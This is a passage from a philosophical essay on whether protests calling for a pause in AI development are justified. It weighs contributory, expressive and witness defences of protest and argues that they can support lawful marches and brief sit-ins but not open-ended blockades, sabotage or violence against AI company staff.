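A small group can also add more when the larger effort is already close to its target. If organisers had good reason to expect 9,800 other people, adding 300 would almost certainly complete the step, and 3 per cent would be far too low. A group can look for decisions that are already close. A legislator who is undecided about sponsoring a bill might change her mind after meeting 30 worried constituents, and 300 might be more than enough. Her sponsorship is worth much less than a treaty, so *V* falls, but Δ*p* may rise by more. The contributory defence is therefore more convincing when organisers can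 name the next decision and the person who will make it.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016) takes a different approach in *The Problem of Collective Impact*. She accepts that one person's act will often make no difference, but denies that this makes it useless. People who vote in a national election often feel that they are helping their candidate to win, though most don't expect their own ballot to decide the result. She thinks they are right that a vote can help without deciding the result.

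She does not mean that every causal contribution helps. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her account as two conditions. An act can help to bring about an outcome only if

1. the outcome might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in this way, and
2. the outcome might happen at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates the limits with passengers bailing out a ship that is taking on water. The passengers do not know that the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time. If they finish first, their bailing is part of what kept the ship afloat, but they did not help in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink.

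If policy shifts only at 10,000 marchers and everyone knows the total will be 500, the 300 marchers fail the second condition, because there is no possibility that enough people will march. Nefsky would not want them to pass. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes someone with a pint of water to give to thousands of thirsty people in a desert. If enough others give theirs, the water will relieve the thirst. But if she knows that nobody else will give any, Nefsky says, membership of a merely imaginary group of givers is no reason to add her pint.

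The result changes if "acting in this way" covers every protest for a pause over the next few years. Nobody knows how many people will eventually take part, or whether a halt will fail for lack of them, so both conditions may hold. But almost any hopeless act belongs to some larger class that isn't hopeless, so this reasoning works only if the early marches help cause the later result. If everyone has forgotten the marches of 2026 by the time governments act, those marches won't have helped a crowd in 2028. And if one bad accident would make governments impose a halt whatever the public did, the marchers are like the passengers on the ship with pumps.

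Even if the marchers pass, Nefsky's account shows only that they have a reason to march, not how strong that reason is. Asker argues that it is not reliably strong enough to meet the standards Nefsky sets for rival theories. This matters much more for a blockade than for a march that only takes up the marchers' free afternoon, because "we might be helping" does not justify keeping a receptionist from her desk.

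### Building for the next shock

Organisers of small protests answer the charge that their crowds are too small to matter by predicting that the crowds will grow. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK made that prediction in February. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post promoting a day of protests in seven countries, asks "how valuable is it to be the founder" if an AI protest movement is going to arise anyway.

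The growth argument behind these remarks is that public opinion about AI may turn suddenly, after an accident or when many people lose their jobs. Because people tend to react late to exponential growth, there may then be little time left to act. A movement starting from nothing would spend that time learning how to get a permit, brief a journalist and keep a crowd peaceful. People who hold small protests learn these things beforehand, and they come away with a list of names and a group of friends who will turn up again. An extra volunteer also matters more in a group of 30 than in a crowd of 30,000.

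A critic can accept the forecast of a sudden turn and still doubt that small protests prepare for it. Some mass protests seem to have grown without small ones before them. One man knew organisers of protests against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, and against a new railway station in his home town. He recalled that people were angry and turned up, with little sign of small protests building up to either. If AI protest will grow in the same way, it will do so with or without the 300.

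The same man also noted that those protests drew on a strong civil society with long experience of fighting large construction projects. Those movements may have skipped small protests because their members had already gained experience in earlier campaigns. Pause groups could try to draw on the experience of unions and climate groups, as Irreplaceable has done, or build their own. The examples show that a movement can start without small marches of its own, though it may still need some preparation.

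PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September 2026 is consistent with both explanations. The news brought people in, as the critics would predict, but an organisation was already there to sign them up. Nobody knows how many would have found or founded another group if PauseAI UK had not existed.

The growth argument allows a rough estimate of what one march adds. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a shock that turns public opinion before the end of 2028, and that having an experienced organisation when it happens raises the chance of a useful delay by 2 percentage points compared with starting from scratch. The organisation then adds 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 percentage points, to the overall chance of a useful delay. If cancelling one march would make the organisation 5 per cent less effective, holding it adds 0.02 points, or 1 chance in 5,000. That chance is small, but because the cause is so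 important, it may well be enough to justify a lawful march that requires little money or effort.

Most of the benefit in the calculation also comes from having an organisation, and a group can train people at workshops or canvass for members without marching. This weakens the case for marching unless organisers can show that it builds the group better than these alternatives do. They may well be able to, since standing in a crowd probably tests a volunteer's commitment better than a video call does, and few newspapers report on workshops. They could check by counting how many people who first came to a march were still active six months later, and comparing them with people who joined in other ways.

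A group's message can also limit its growth. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial that Social Change Lab, a research organisation, ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Reading about human extinction left them less willing to act than reading about any other harm from AI, with a score of 14 out of 100. A group that recruits only people who fear extinction may train excellent core members but never attract large numbers. It will grow faster if it welcomes everyone who is angry about AI, but the new members may want something other than a pause.

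### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

The formula can produce alarming results when human survival is at stake. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800 million lives on average. A march that raises the chance of a halt by one in a million would then save 800 lives on average, which makes any ordinary objection to it seem trivial.

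Suppose someone proposes a reckless act of sabotage that will kill one bystander, and says it would raise the chance of a halt by one in a hundred million. By the same arithmetic, that increase is worth eight lives, so the formula favours the sabotage. If the sabotage would kill ten people, he can start counting future generations, and the number of lives at stake becomes so large that no probability is too small to justify it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It should worry supporters of the contributory defence, because they too rely on small chances of a very large good.

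One reply is that he has left out the chance of a setback, which the enormous stakes multiply as well. If killing someone has even two chances in a hundred million of preventing a halt that would otherwise have happened, the sabotage loses 16 lives on average and saves eight. A killing would probably damage the cause far more than that. So vast stakes do not automatically favour action, but they do make it much more important to know whether the action helps or harms.

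But this reply depends on the numbers, and he can always invent better ones. The more important problem is that he has no good evidence for his one in a hundred million. An airline knows roughly how often an engine fails, even though failures are rare, because engines have run for millions of hours. Nobody has comparable evidence about the effect of sabotage on an AI treaty, and no study could distinguish a gain of one in a hundred million from a loss of the same size. A judge should refuse to multiply a number like that by 800 million, because it reflects only a hope.

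Refusing to count very small chances is also risky. If each of 10,000 marchers ignores her own contribution because it is too small to measure, together they ignore the effect of a crowd that might change policy. Estimating the effect of the whole group's action, and asking for evidence of that effect, avoids this mistake. The marchers can cite studies of rallies and votes, though these fit AI imperfectly, while the saboteur has no comparable evidence.

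Evidence alone may not be a sufficient safeguard, because someone might produce a well-supported estimate that a terrible act has a small chance of doing immense good. Most people would still want to forbid the act. They can do so by using expected value only to choose among acts that impose little on others, and by refusing to let a small chance of a great good justify serious harm to someone who has not agreed to it. This requires a line between small burdens and serious harms. Any exact line will look arbitrary, but a lost afternoon is clearly a small burden and a death is clearly a serious harm.

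A version of the problem remains even for harmless protests. If a march saves 800 lives on average, staying at home looks monstrous. Nefsky describes the same difficulty in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, using two drivers. Ms Lavish drives her enormous car for fun most Sundays and wastes energy in every other way she can. Ms Green lives very frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Ms Green's trips can produce exactly as much carbon dioxide as one of Ms Lavish's, so on an expected-value calculation, either both trips are wrong or the chance of doing harm is too small to make either wrong.

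Nefsky notes that protests raise the same problem, since it is hard to believe that a government's decision will depend on whether one ordinary person attends. Someone who has marched nine times and wants to spend the tenth Saturday with her daughter is in Ms Green's position. Her absence has the same effect as that of a neighbour who has never marched and never will. Nefsky's solution is what Immanuel Kant called an imperfect duty, which here means a duty to do one's part often enough, but not at every opportunity. The marcher has met that duty, unlike her neighbour. This is a better account of what people owe a movement than multiplying lives by probabilities, and it lets organisers ask for help without telling tired volunteers that they are killing people by resting.

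### When a protest might do harm

The formula gives a positive result only if Δ*p* × *V* is larger than *q* × *L*, and nobody has measured either for a small AI protest. *The International PauseAI Protest* is unusually open about this uncertainty for a post meant to recruit protesters. Protest might give politicians a public mandate for useful regulation, or it might make a pause look like the policy of extreme radicals. It might turn AI into a partisan dispute, after which nothing gets done, or use up goodwill that insiders need in governments and AI companies. It might also show that people who talk about extinction mean what they say, since outsiders can reasonably ask why they aren't protesting.

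Little evidence exists to settle these questions. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* predicts that small protests will introduce most people to AI risk through "those crazy fringe protestors" and so sabotage later attempts at persuasion. Challenged to support this, its author admitted that it came from an intuitive model that might be wrong, and asked whether anyone had evidence that small protests help. A donor to two PauseAI organisations looked for such evidence and, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), reports growing confidence that peaceful demonstrations have a positive effect. But the good studies covered nationwide protests, and the donor found no good evidence on small ones.

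A protest's expected value falls quickly when it might do harm instead of good. Suppose a march will shift the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, but has a 45 per cent chance of shifting it in the wrong direction. The expected gain is 0.055 minus 0.045, or 0.01 points, a tenth of what it would be if the march were certain to help. If the chance of harm is even slightly over half, the expected gain is negative and the march should not go ahead.

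Some people take this further and say that nobody can ever know whether an act will do more good than harm, because every act has endless unforeseeable effects. A march delays a bus, a passenger misses a meeting, and years later a different person is running an AI company. Nefsky's discussion of the weather suggests an answer to this extreme version. A short car journey could set off a storm through a long chain of tiny disturbances, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so these possibilities cancel out. Likewise, the delayed bus gives no more reason to stay at home than to march.

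Polarisation and lost goodwill do not cancel out like this, because there are particular reasons to expect them, and the benefits may not be as large. The best reply to this more limited worry begins with the fact that staying at home also has uncertain effects. If protesters leave the subject to lobbyists, politicians may conclude that the public doesn't care. Quiet work inside an AI company could help to make it safer, or it could make a reckless project look respectable. Someone who rejects protest because its effects are uncertain would have to reject most of the alternatives for the same reason.

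That reply works for a lawful march but not for a blockade. When a blockade could either help or harm the cause, its only certain effect is the burden on the employees it keeps out. Organisers of a blockade therefore need positive evidence that it helps, while organisers of a march may reasonably go ahead if the reasons modestly favour it and stop if the balance turns against it.

A small group can stop more easily than a large one, which is a problem for the argument that a small protest is worthwhile because it may grow. If it does grow, its organisers may not be able to steer it. Critics of mass movements point to environmental groups that spent years opposing nuclear power, although it produces very little carbon dioxide. Supporters point to the abolitionists and the suffragettes. Both are right about their examples, so an organiser who hopes for a crowd of 100,000 should think early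 about what it will demand when she is no longer in charge, and write the group's aims and rules while she still can.

She can also learn more about whether protest helps or harms while the movement is small. For the next day of rallies like that of 14 November, organisers could list forty cities where they could hold a rally and pick twenty at random to have one. A month later, volunteers in all forty could ask their local legislators for a meeting about AI and record how many agree. Comparing so few cities would detect only a large effect, but organisers most need to know about a large harmful effect before they recruit anyone else.

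## Protest as a fitting response to a wrong

The contributory defence cannot justify a march that does nothing to bring a pause closer. Its participants may still think they were right to go, because somebody was wronging them and they objected. The expressive defence is the claim that a protest is justified as a fitting response to a wrong, apart from its effects. Philosophers have developed it mostly through cases far worse than a dispute over AI, in which people fight back knowing they will lose.

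### Fighting without hope

In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. They did not expect to defeat the German army or to survive. One of their leaders called the uprising a struggle for "three lines in history". Hardly anyone thinks they acted wrongly. But if killing in self-defence requires a reasonable chance of averting the threat, the fighters could not justify killing German soldiers as self-defence.

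Futile acts of resistance also seem to fail the necessity condition. An act that cannot stop an attack cannot be the least harmful way of stopping it, so the harm it does looks gratuitous. Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, calls this the puzzle of futile resistance. The puzzle also arises between individuals. Helen Frowe imagines a woman who cannot stop a man from raping her but can break his wrist, and most people think she may break it.

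Flanigan mentions three quick answers, which most writers on the subject reject. The first is that futile resistance might be wrong but blameless, which still counts the ghetto uprising as wrong. The second is that it might deter later attackers, but then the fighters' right to resist depends on whether some future persecutor would hear about them. The third is that the attacker might deserve the harm, which seems to let the woman break the man's wrist a year later, when she is in no danger from him.

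The philosopher Daniel Statman argues that the fighters in the Warsaw uprising faced two threats. The Germans threatened their lives, and also their honour, by treating them as objects. The fighters could do nothing about the first threat, but they protected their honour by resisting, which showed the Germans, themselves and anyone watching that they were not things to trample on. Statman thinks that determined resistance almost always achieves this goal, so it meets the success condition. Jeff McMahan and Frowe accept versions of this solution, although McMahan speaks of dignity and Frowe of moral standing.

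If Statman is right, the success condition hardly limits protest. A pause group with no hope of stopping OpenAI could say that it was protesting to defend its members' honour, and the protest itself would achieve that aim.

Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, asks whether people who do not fight back lose their honour. If they do, then a rape victim who froze, or a family in Warsaw that boarded the train, has become less worthy of respect and ought to feel ashamed, which is repugnant. If they don't, nobody needs violence to protect her honour, and breaking the man's wrist again fails the necessity condition. Hereth admits that this result may be repugnant too, since it still forbids the woman to break his wrist. The dilemma counts against Statman's solution but leaves the puzzle unsolved.

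A pause group that claimed to be defending its dignity against AI companies would also face this objection. Hardly any of the people whom AI may endanger have ever joined a march. If the rest have all kept their dignity, then marching was not necessary to keep it.

Another objection is that honour would permit too much. Hereth attributes it to the philosopher Joseph Bowen, and Flanigan's notes explain the reasoning. If a victim may harm her attacker to protect her standing, she may have to harm him after the attack is over, because he may go on despising her. Frowe replies that the threat to her standing ends when the attack does, but Bowen is not convinced. In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen also makes almost the opposite objection, that honour cannot justify harming an attacker at all. He argues that anyone who thinks the harm is expressive must explain why a harmless act would not do.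 A good solution therefore has to explain why harm is sometimes appropriate and where it must stop.

Flanigan also thinks that adding the insult of a wrong to the injury can give the insult too much weight. He imagines an attacker whose beating will leave the victim needing a wheelchair for a long time, and whose hatred makes the assault 40 per cent worse. Neither the injury nor the insult alone would justify killing the attacker, but if the two add up, together they might. Protesters could misuse the same reasoning by adding a company's disrespect to the danger it creates, and claiming a right to do more harm than the danger alone would justify.

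In *How to Read a Riot*, Mouser (2024) tries to keep what is right in Statman's idea by widening the success condition. Mouser imagines a state that knows the philosophy of self-defence and equips its police so well that no protest can achieve anything. It would be absurd if the state could make protest wrong just by making it hopeless. Mouser argues that a state which ignores some citizens' basic rights for years harms them in two ways. It leaves them poorer or less safe, and it denies that they fully count as persons. Someone who resists may fail to change any policy and still succeed in asserting that she is a person. Mouser calls this success in "existential" terms and thinks it is always available. It concerns dignity, the respect due to everyone, rather than honour, which a person can lose.

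Protesters can always meet the wider success condition, so it does not help them choose between a march and a riot. Mouser leaves that choice to the other two conditions. Proportionality may forbid a protest if, for example, the state would slaughter a whole neighbourhood in response. Necessity may require a milder protest if that could also be expected to succeed, in either sense. The wider success condition therefore does much more to justify a hopeless march than a hopeless blockade, because people at a blockade could usually have asserted their dignity by marching.

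### Saying no

Flanigan raises a separate problem about dignity in arguing against McMahan and Frowe. If nobody can lose her dignity, it is hard to see how harming an attacker defends it. People do not usually have a right to hurt others to affirm something that is true anyway.

Flanigan concludes that futile resistance is protest rather than defence, meaning that it expresses the resisters' rejection of a wrong. His example is Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery and later wrote about his fight with a "slave breaker" named Covey. When Covey asked whether he meant to keep resisting, Douglass said that he did, "come what might". Covey failed to beat him and never harmed him again, but Douglass could not have known that beforehand. Flanigan thinks Douglass's resistance would have been justified even if he had lost, because it was the fitting response to how Covey had treated him.

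A response is fitting when its object merits it, regardless of the response's results. Kindness merits gratitude, for example, and wrongdoing merits blame. It is fitting to thank a dying friend for her kindness even though your thanks will not make her kinder in future. Flanigan places fitting responses between the permitted and the required, since blaming a blameworthy person is more than merely allowed, but nobody has a duty to blame everyone who deserves it.

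He sets three conditions for a fitting protest and illustrates them with a story about a school bully. Chet keeps taking lunch money from Loren, a smaller boy. Loren kicks Chet in the shin, knowing that this will not stop him and may make him angrier.

The protest must be aimed at the right target, so Loren may kick Chet but not Chet's little sister. For the same reason, Flanigan thinks rioters in Detroit in 1967 could not have justified crossing the river to burn shops in Windsor, Ontario. The protest must also be proportionate to the wrong, so stabbing Chet's hand with a sharp pencil may be too much, depending on how bad the bullying is. Finally, it must adequately express rejection of the wrong. Mumbling "thanks" to someone who has saved your life is inadequate, and Flanigan thinks quietly saying "no" to a grave wrong can be inadequate in the same way.

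Flanigan avoids the charge that forceful protest is gratuitous by treating adequacy as a minimum, whereas the necessity condition sets a maximum. Loren's kick would be more than he needed if the aim were only to communicate "no", but the aim is to say it in a way that matches the wrong. Victims may still choose to do less, because they often let down only themselves by staying silent.

In *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, Flanigan reserves force for the "circumstances of futility", in which a wrongdoer also closes off the victim's ways of stopping the wrong and leaves her to choose between submission and a fight she will lose. Hopelessness alone is not enough. He compares forbidding force in these circumstances to telling a kidnapped woman that she may not hurt her kidnapper because he has just built a fence, so hurting him would no longer help her escape. Flanigan thinks that closing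 off a victim's options in this way shows a profound disregard for her, and that forceful protest is sometimes the only adequate way to reject it.

Flanigan draws on Bernard Boxill, who argued in 1976 that people who protest a wrong against them express "a righteous and self-respecting concern" for themselves. In Boxill's view, protest affirms, without trying to prove, that a victim has rights, and people typically turn to it once the time for persuasion has passed. It can also give the protester evidence of her own self-respect. Flanigan accepts that protest may do this but denies that this is what justifies it. A victim who is already sure of her worth may also protest, and so may someone acting for another person, even though she cannot prove that person's self-respect for him.

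Boxill's account only partly fits pause groups, because they still march to persuade legislators as well as to object. Self-respect is also a benefit to the protester, so like the friendships people make at a sit-in, it does not help to justify keeping a receptionist from her desk.

Amia Srinivasan, another philosopher whom Flanigan cites, similarly argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits the injustice that provoked it, even if showing it makes the victim's position worse. She considers it a further injustice to be forced to choose between "improving one's lot and justified rage". A campaigner who really is in danger but has to stay calm so that a minister will keep listening faces a mild form of this choice. Her advisers may be right that she should stay calm, but they would be wrong to infer that she has nothing to be angry about. Still, apt anger does not justify every way of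 showing it. For example, a tenant with good reason to be furious with her landlord is not entitled to break his windows.

### Is an AI company doing this kind of wrong?

The attackers in Flanigan's examples harm their victims directly and deliberately, whereas pause groups accuse AI companies of exposing people to a risk of death without asking them. Even if the groups are right about the danger, responses that fit a deliberate attack may not fit the imposition of a risk.

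A risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrians he passed, because he risked their lives for his own convenience. But imposing a risk without consent is not always wrong. Sober drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, nor do airlines ask the people whose houses they fly over. Most people find these risks reasonable because they are small, nearly everyone shares the benefits, and public rules limit them. Pause groups can argue that advanced AI differs on at least two of these counts. They think the risk is enormous, and under the accord that six companies signed in September 2026, those companies police themselves.

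Disagreement about the size of the risk matters less than it may seem. Suppose protesters put the chance that a company's next system will kill everyone at 1 in 10, while the company puts it at 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that means 800 million deaths on average by the protesters' estimate and 800,000 by the company's. Few people would let a mining firm take even the smaller risk on its own authority. But if the company has good grounds for believing the chance is one in a billion, the average is eight deaths, and the company seems more like an airline, which also exposes people to small risks.

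The company's reasons also matter, because on Flanigan's account forceful protest responds to a wrongdoer's disregard for others. An executive who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible does not show disregard for other people's lives, while one who thinks it is high and hides this is much closer to Chet. Many cases will fall in between. For example, an executive may admit the danger but say that a less careful rival would build the system if he stopped. He is at least giving the people he endangers a reason, even if they find it a bad one. Flanigan takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson the idea that resentment is a fitting response to indifference as well as malice, so resentment of a reckless company can be fitting without proof that it wants to hurt anybody.

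The comparison does not hold for futility. A worldwide halt by the end of 2028 may be very unlikely, but people who want one can still vote, sue, publish, lobby and march past the companies' offices. A company that hires lobbyists weakens these means but does not remove them. If it got critics jailed for publishing evidence, or secretly controlled the regulator they complained to, that would be much more like building the kidnapper's fence. As things stand, a pause group may have good reason to protest against a wrong, but it lacks the special reason Flanigan gives for using force.

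Expressive protest is also riskier when the outcome is still open. The fighters in Warsaw had almost nothing left to lose, but a pause group can lose a great deal. A protest that feels right to its members may turn an undecided legislator against a pause, which would harm everyone else whom AI endangers. Mouser quotes a passage in which Avia Pasternak considers self-respect as a defence of rioting and finds it even less persuasive if the riot would leave other oppressed people worse off. Flanigan says that a fitting protest is permissible only if all else is equal, and accepts that harmful results can count against it. A pause group therefore still has to weigh such results even if it calls its protest expressive.

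### Who may object, and to whom?

If a reckless company endangers everyone, everyone has a complaint, including the protesters. They can object on their own behalf without anyone's permission. They may also object for people who cannot, such as young children, but Flanigan's account is more demanding in this case. A victim may drop only her own complaint, and Flanigan thinks a person who protests for others can fail them by doing too little. This gives parents in a pause group a reason to speak up that a childless marcher may lack, but it doesn't give either of them a right to burden other people more heavily.

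Flanigan says that fitting protest must address the person or organisation responsible. An AI company is a reasonable target because it decides to train the system, and its head office is a natural place to object. Flanigan thinks it may be enough that the executives could listen, even if they refuse to, just as a judge's condemnation is worth stating to a defendant who covers his ears.

Governments share responsibility for the training if they could stop it and choose not to. By this test, a march to the White House is better directed than a march to Downing Street, since a British ban would leave American developers free to continue. Londoners can still fittingly object to what their own government does, such as welcoming a reckless company or refusing to support a treaty.

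Drivers are a poor target for a protest against an AI company. Flanigan suggests that citizens of a democracy may share some liability for what their government does in their name, and a protester might try to justify disrupting drivers on this basis. But a private company does not train its models in drivers' names, and some drivers may already have complained to their representatives about it. A campaign that blocks a motorway to object to OpenAI puts much of the burden on people who have not wronged the protesters. The campaign might defend the blockade by its effects, but then the blockade has to meet the tests of success and proportionality.

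### Being right and being reasonable

Flanigan defines protest as rejecting what the protester *takes* to be a wrong, so people who are mistaken about the wrong are still protesting. But he says that the justification of a violent protest depends on whether its moral claims are true. Similarly, on Mouser's account, even a peaceful sit-in against the result of the 2020 American presidential election could not count as a justified defensive harm, because there was no genuine harm to resist.

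Gratitude works the same way. Suppose you receive an anonymous gift and thank your neighbour because the evidence points to them, but your sister sent it. You acted reasonably and nobody should blame you, but your neighbour had not earned your thanks. Likewise, people who accuse a company on good but misleading evidence may be blameless, although the company did not merit the accusation.

For a protest against an AI company to be fitting, the protesters must be right that the company is taking a risk it has no right to take, given the evidence available now. They don't have to be right that the next system will kill everyone, just as a pedestrian can complain about a drunk driver without having been hit. The protest may still have been fitting if the system turns out to be harmless, but not if a fair reading of the evidence shows that the risk was always tiny.

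Nobody can settle that question before a march, so a judge has to decide how much error to tolerate. Reasonable belief should be enough for a lawful march, because a company can answer a mistaken accusation and get on with its work. More harmful protests require more confidence. Suppose organisers are 60 per cent sure that a company is wronging the public. If they keep 200 employees out of their office, they accept a 40 per cent chance of burdening those employees over a wrong that the company has not committed, and their sincerity does not lessen that burden.

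To hold a reasonable belief, a protester should also know the best arguments against a pause and be able to say why they don't persuade her. If she has read only her own group's leaflets, feeling sure is not enough.

### Is a march enough?

If a lawful march adequately expresses the protesters' rejection of the AI race, it is hard to see why anyone would need to blockade an office to express it. Flanigan considers a similar objection to violent protest. Martin Luther King's marches from Selma to Montgomery were powerful and non-violent, so critics of violent protest may ask why victims of such wrongs would ever need violence to reject them.

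Flanigan replies in part that non-violence often places a greater burden on victims. Many civil rights marchers suffered severe beatings, and some died. He thinks victims need not accept extra burdens to spare the people who wrong them. That reply does not help a pause group justify doing more than marching. A lawful march through London or San Francisco takes up a protester's afternoon, while a blockade may lead to her arrest and a criminal record. If both express the same objection, the march is easier on her as well as on the employees.

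Flanigan also replies that non-violence, as King and Gandhi understood it, shows wrongdoers a love they have not earned. He regards this as a permissible act of grace rather than the fitting response, much as someone may forgive a person who still deserves blame. This may be true of some non-violent protest, but a march need not be gracious. A crowd outside OpenAI can call the company reckless and demand that it stop, without violence or any show of love. Flanigan does not show why an angry but peaceful protest like this would be an inadequate rejection of what the company is doing.

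A better argument against treating a march as enough is that a greater wrong calls for a stronger response, and the wrong that pause groups allege could hardly be greater. If a company is risking every human life, two hours of walking with placards can look absurdly mild. People who warn of extinction and then go home may seem not to believe what they say.

But protesters can express more without making other people bear the burden. Someone may thank the doctor who saved her child with a large gift from her own savings, but not with her neighbour's car. People who find a march too mild can return every week, stand outside an office through the winter, or give up well-paid work to campaign. They express more by sacrificing more themselves, while the burden on employees hardly changes. Flanigan points to hunger strikes as a sign that people can waive their own claim not to suffer from a protest,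 but protesters can't waive a receptionist's claim for her.

A short, symbolic act of civil disobedience is harder to judge. Suppose 20 people sit in a company's doorway for ten minutes, read out a statement and leave. If 200 employees have to wait, they lose a total of about 33 hours. In a three-hour blockade, they would lose 600. Breaking the law may add something that a march lacks, since it shows that the protesters will accept punishment rather than carry on as normal. But the ten-minute sit-in already shows this. A longer blockade mostly adds pressure on the company, which has to be justified by its likely effects.

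The expressive defence is therefore enough to justify a lawful, well-aimed march, even one with no chance of changing anything. It may also justify a brief sit-in, provided the protesters have strong grounds for their accusation and a march would not express it adequately. It does not justify an open-ended blockade like the one Stop AI has proposed. The organisers of such a blockade aim to stop the company, so they have to show that the blockade could do so.

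### Why the defence does not reach violence

Flanigan thinks that violence can be a fitting protest, as in a slave revolt. He stresses that he never argues that anyone *should* commit political violence, only that people sometimes may. His conditions do not support attacking the staff of AI companies, though a reader who believes that these companies are about to kill everybody might conclude that such attacks would be fitting.

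The first obstacle is that critics of AI companies are not in the circumstances of futility. They can still object in public and campaign for laws, and executives and politicians sometimes answer them. Violence is not their only remaining option, so the attacker lacks the reason that makes force fitting in Flanigan's examples.

An employee is also the wrong target. Flanigan describes an innocent prisoner who can escape execution only by killing a guard. The guard doesn't know she is innocent and couldn't assess the evidence. Flanigan doubts that the guard is responsible enough to make killing him permissible, even to save her life, and notes that the people within reach in large organisations are often the least responsible. Someone waiting outside an AI company is likely to meet a receptionist, a cleaner or a junior engineer, and might also meet one of the employees who signed the letter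 asking for a way to slow AI development.

According to Flanigan, how much harm a person may have to bear depends on that person's share of responsibility for the danger. An attacker therefore cannot justify an injury just because it is small compared with the deaths of 8 billion people. An engineer who improves a chatbot's spelling has not tried to kill everyone, and nobody may treat her as if she were responsible for the whole danger.

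Flanigan allows that prisoners might fittingly use force against guards who share responsibility for an unjust confinement, even if nobody could escape as a result. Those prisoners have lost nearly every other way of objecting, and the guards are personally keeping them there. Employees of AI companies do not hold their critics captive. A chief executive has much more control than an engineer, and so more responsibility, but critics can still object without force by questioning him, publishing replies to him and asking legislators to constrain him.

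Killing is even harder to defend as expression. Flanigan says that his account does not normally permit it, because someone who can kill an attacker can usually defend herself, so her situation is not futile. It is also unclear how anyone could express something to a person by killing him. Flanigan leaves open a rare exception for killing one agent of an oppressive system that the victims cannot topple, if the killing could address the system as a whole and that agent were sufficiently liable. Even with this exception, his account would not justify an attack on AI staff, because the circumstances of futility are missing.

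An attacker may then say that he is trying to prevent a catastrophe, not to express anything. The ordinary rules of defensive harm would then apply again, and he would have to show that the killing would probably prevent the catastrophe, that nothing less harmful would, and that his victim was liable to be killed. He could not meet even the first condition, because colleagues can take over a dead employee's work and rival companies would carry on. Switching between the two defences does not help him, because neither justifies the attack.

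This matters because some people do lose faith in peaceful means. Sam Kirchner's alleged assault on another Stop AI leader in November 2025, during a dispute over non-violence, may be an example. Outsiders cannot be sure what he believed or intended, but the group took the danger seriously enough to warn the authorities and the companies it was protesting against.

Anyone who despaired of peaceful protest in November 2025 did so too early. Within a year, AI employees had petitioned their government for a way to slow down, and two leading companies had paused some of their training. Protest may have had little to do with either event, but both show that the people running and staffing these companies could still change course without being forced to.

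The expressive defence can ease such despair or deepen it. A member who values marches only as a way to stop AI will take each failure as evidence that marching is useless. If she also sees marching as an honest objection to a wrong, she has a reason to return that does not depend on winning. But if she believes a response must be adequate to the wrong, and thinks about extinction every day, she may feel that no peaceful act is strong enough. Organisers who speak of a fitting response should therefore say plainly that the hardship of any action more demanding than a march must fall on the protesters themselves.

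## Protest as witness

The witness defence is the claim that a protest is justified as public testimony to a truth, or as refusal to be party to a wrong, usually at some sacrifice to the protester. A woman who stands outside OpenAI's office every Friday with a placard may expect nothing to come of it. If asked why she bothers, she may answer that she thinks the company is endangering everybody and she can't know that and keep quiet. Her answer is a version of the witness defence because it appeals to her own refusal to stay silent, whereas the expressive defence depends on whether her protest matches the wrong.

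Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, notes that "martyr" is the Greek word for a witness. He defines a martyr as someone who testifies to something she believes and suffers a substantial loss for it, though not necessarily death, because other people oppose her cause. A man who ruins himself to build a monument to a universally admired hero is not a martyr, because nobody opposes him. The early Church told Christians to refuse to take part in pagan sacrifices whether or not any good would come of refusing, and Adams wants to explain why even people who don't share their faith admire those who refused.

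### Truth, refusal, solidarity and record

Quakers, members of a Christian movement that arose in seventeenth-century England, have long described their public commitments as testimonies. In January 1661, after another sect staged an armed rising in London, Quaker leaders gave King Charles II a declaration that renounced fighting "for any end". They called it their testimony to the whole world. The wording rules out fighting even for good results and so seems to leave no room for weighing consequences, but the leaders also hoped to clear the Quakers' name after the authorities had jailed thousands of them as suspected rebels.

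The American writer Henry David Thoreau is the usual example of refusing to be party to a wrong. For years he withheld his state poll tax in protest at slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war against Mexico. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Civil Disobedience*, a constable took him to jail in 1846. Thoreau wrote afterwards in an essay that a man has no duty to devote himself to ending even an enormous wrong, but must at least "wash his hands of it". Yet in the same essay he predicted that slavery would end in America if one honest man withdrew his cooperation and went to jail. Thoreau was released the next day because somebody else paid his tax, and slavery continued until 1865.

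A witness may also stand with the people a wrong affects, sometimes by sharing their danger. In September 1971 a crew sailed from Vancouver towards Amchitka, an Alaskan island where the United States was about to test a nuclear bomb. Several founders of the campaign, which became Greenpeace, were Quakers, and they brought the idea of bearing witness by being present at a wrong. They also hoped their presence would stop the test. The boat never reached the island, and the test went ahead that November. The United States later stopped testing there, which Greenpeace counts as a victory.

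Other witnesses want to leave a record. In 1980 eight Christian peace activists, later known as the Plowshares Eight, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and waited for the police. They took the gesture from Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. They could not have expected to disarm the United States by denting a few nose cones, but they tried to use their trial to put the case against nuclear weapons before the public.

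All of these people cared about results, and some made extravagant predictions. Unlike ordinary campaigners, they claimed that they would have had reason to act even with no hope of success. The witness defence has to support this claim, because a protester who acts only because she might succeed needs the contributory defence instead.

### Dissociating oneself from a wrong

Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, starts with a protest that will not move the wrongdoers, carries some risk, and may do other people as much harm as good. Some people say one cannot stand silently by. Others call the protest foolish and suspect the protester only wants to be, or to look, morally "pure". Hill thinks the second view is easy to understand, since it judges acts by their probable consequences, but that the first needs more explanation.

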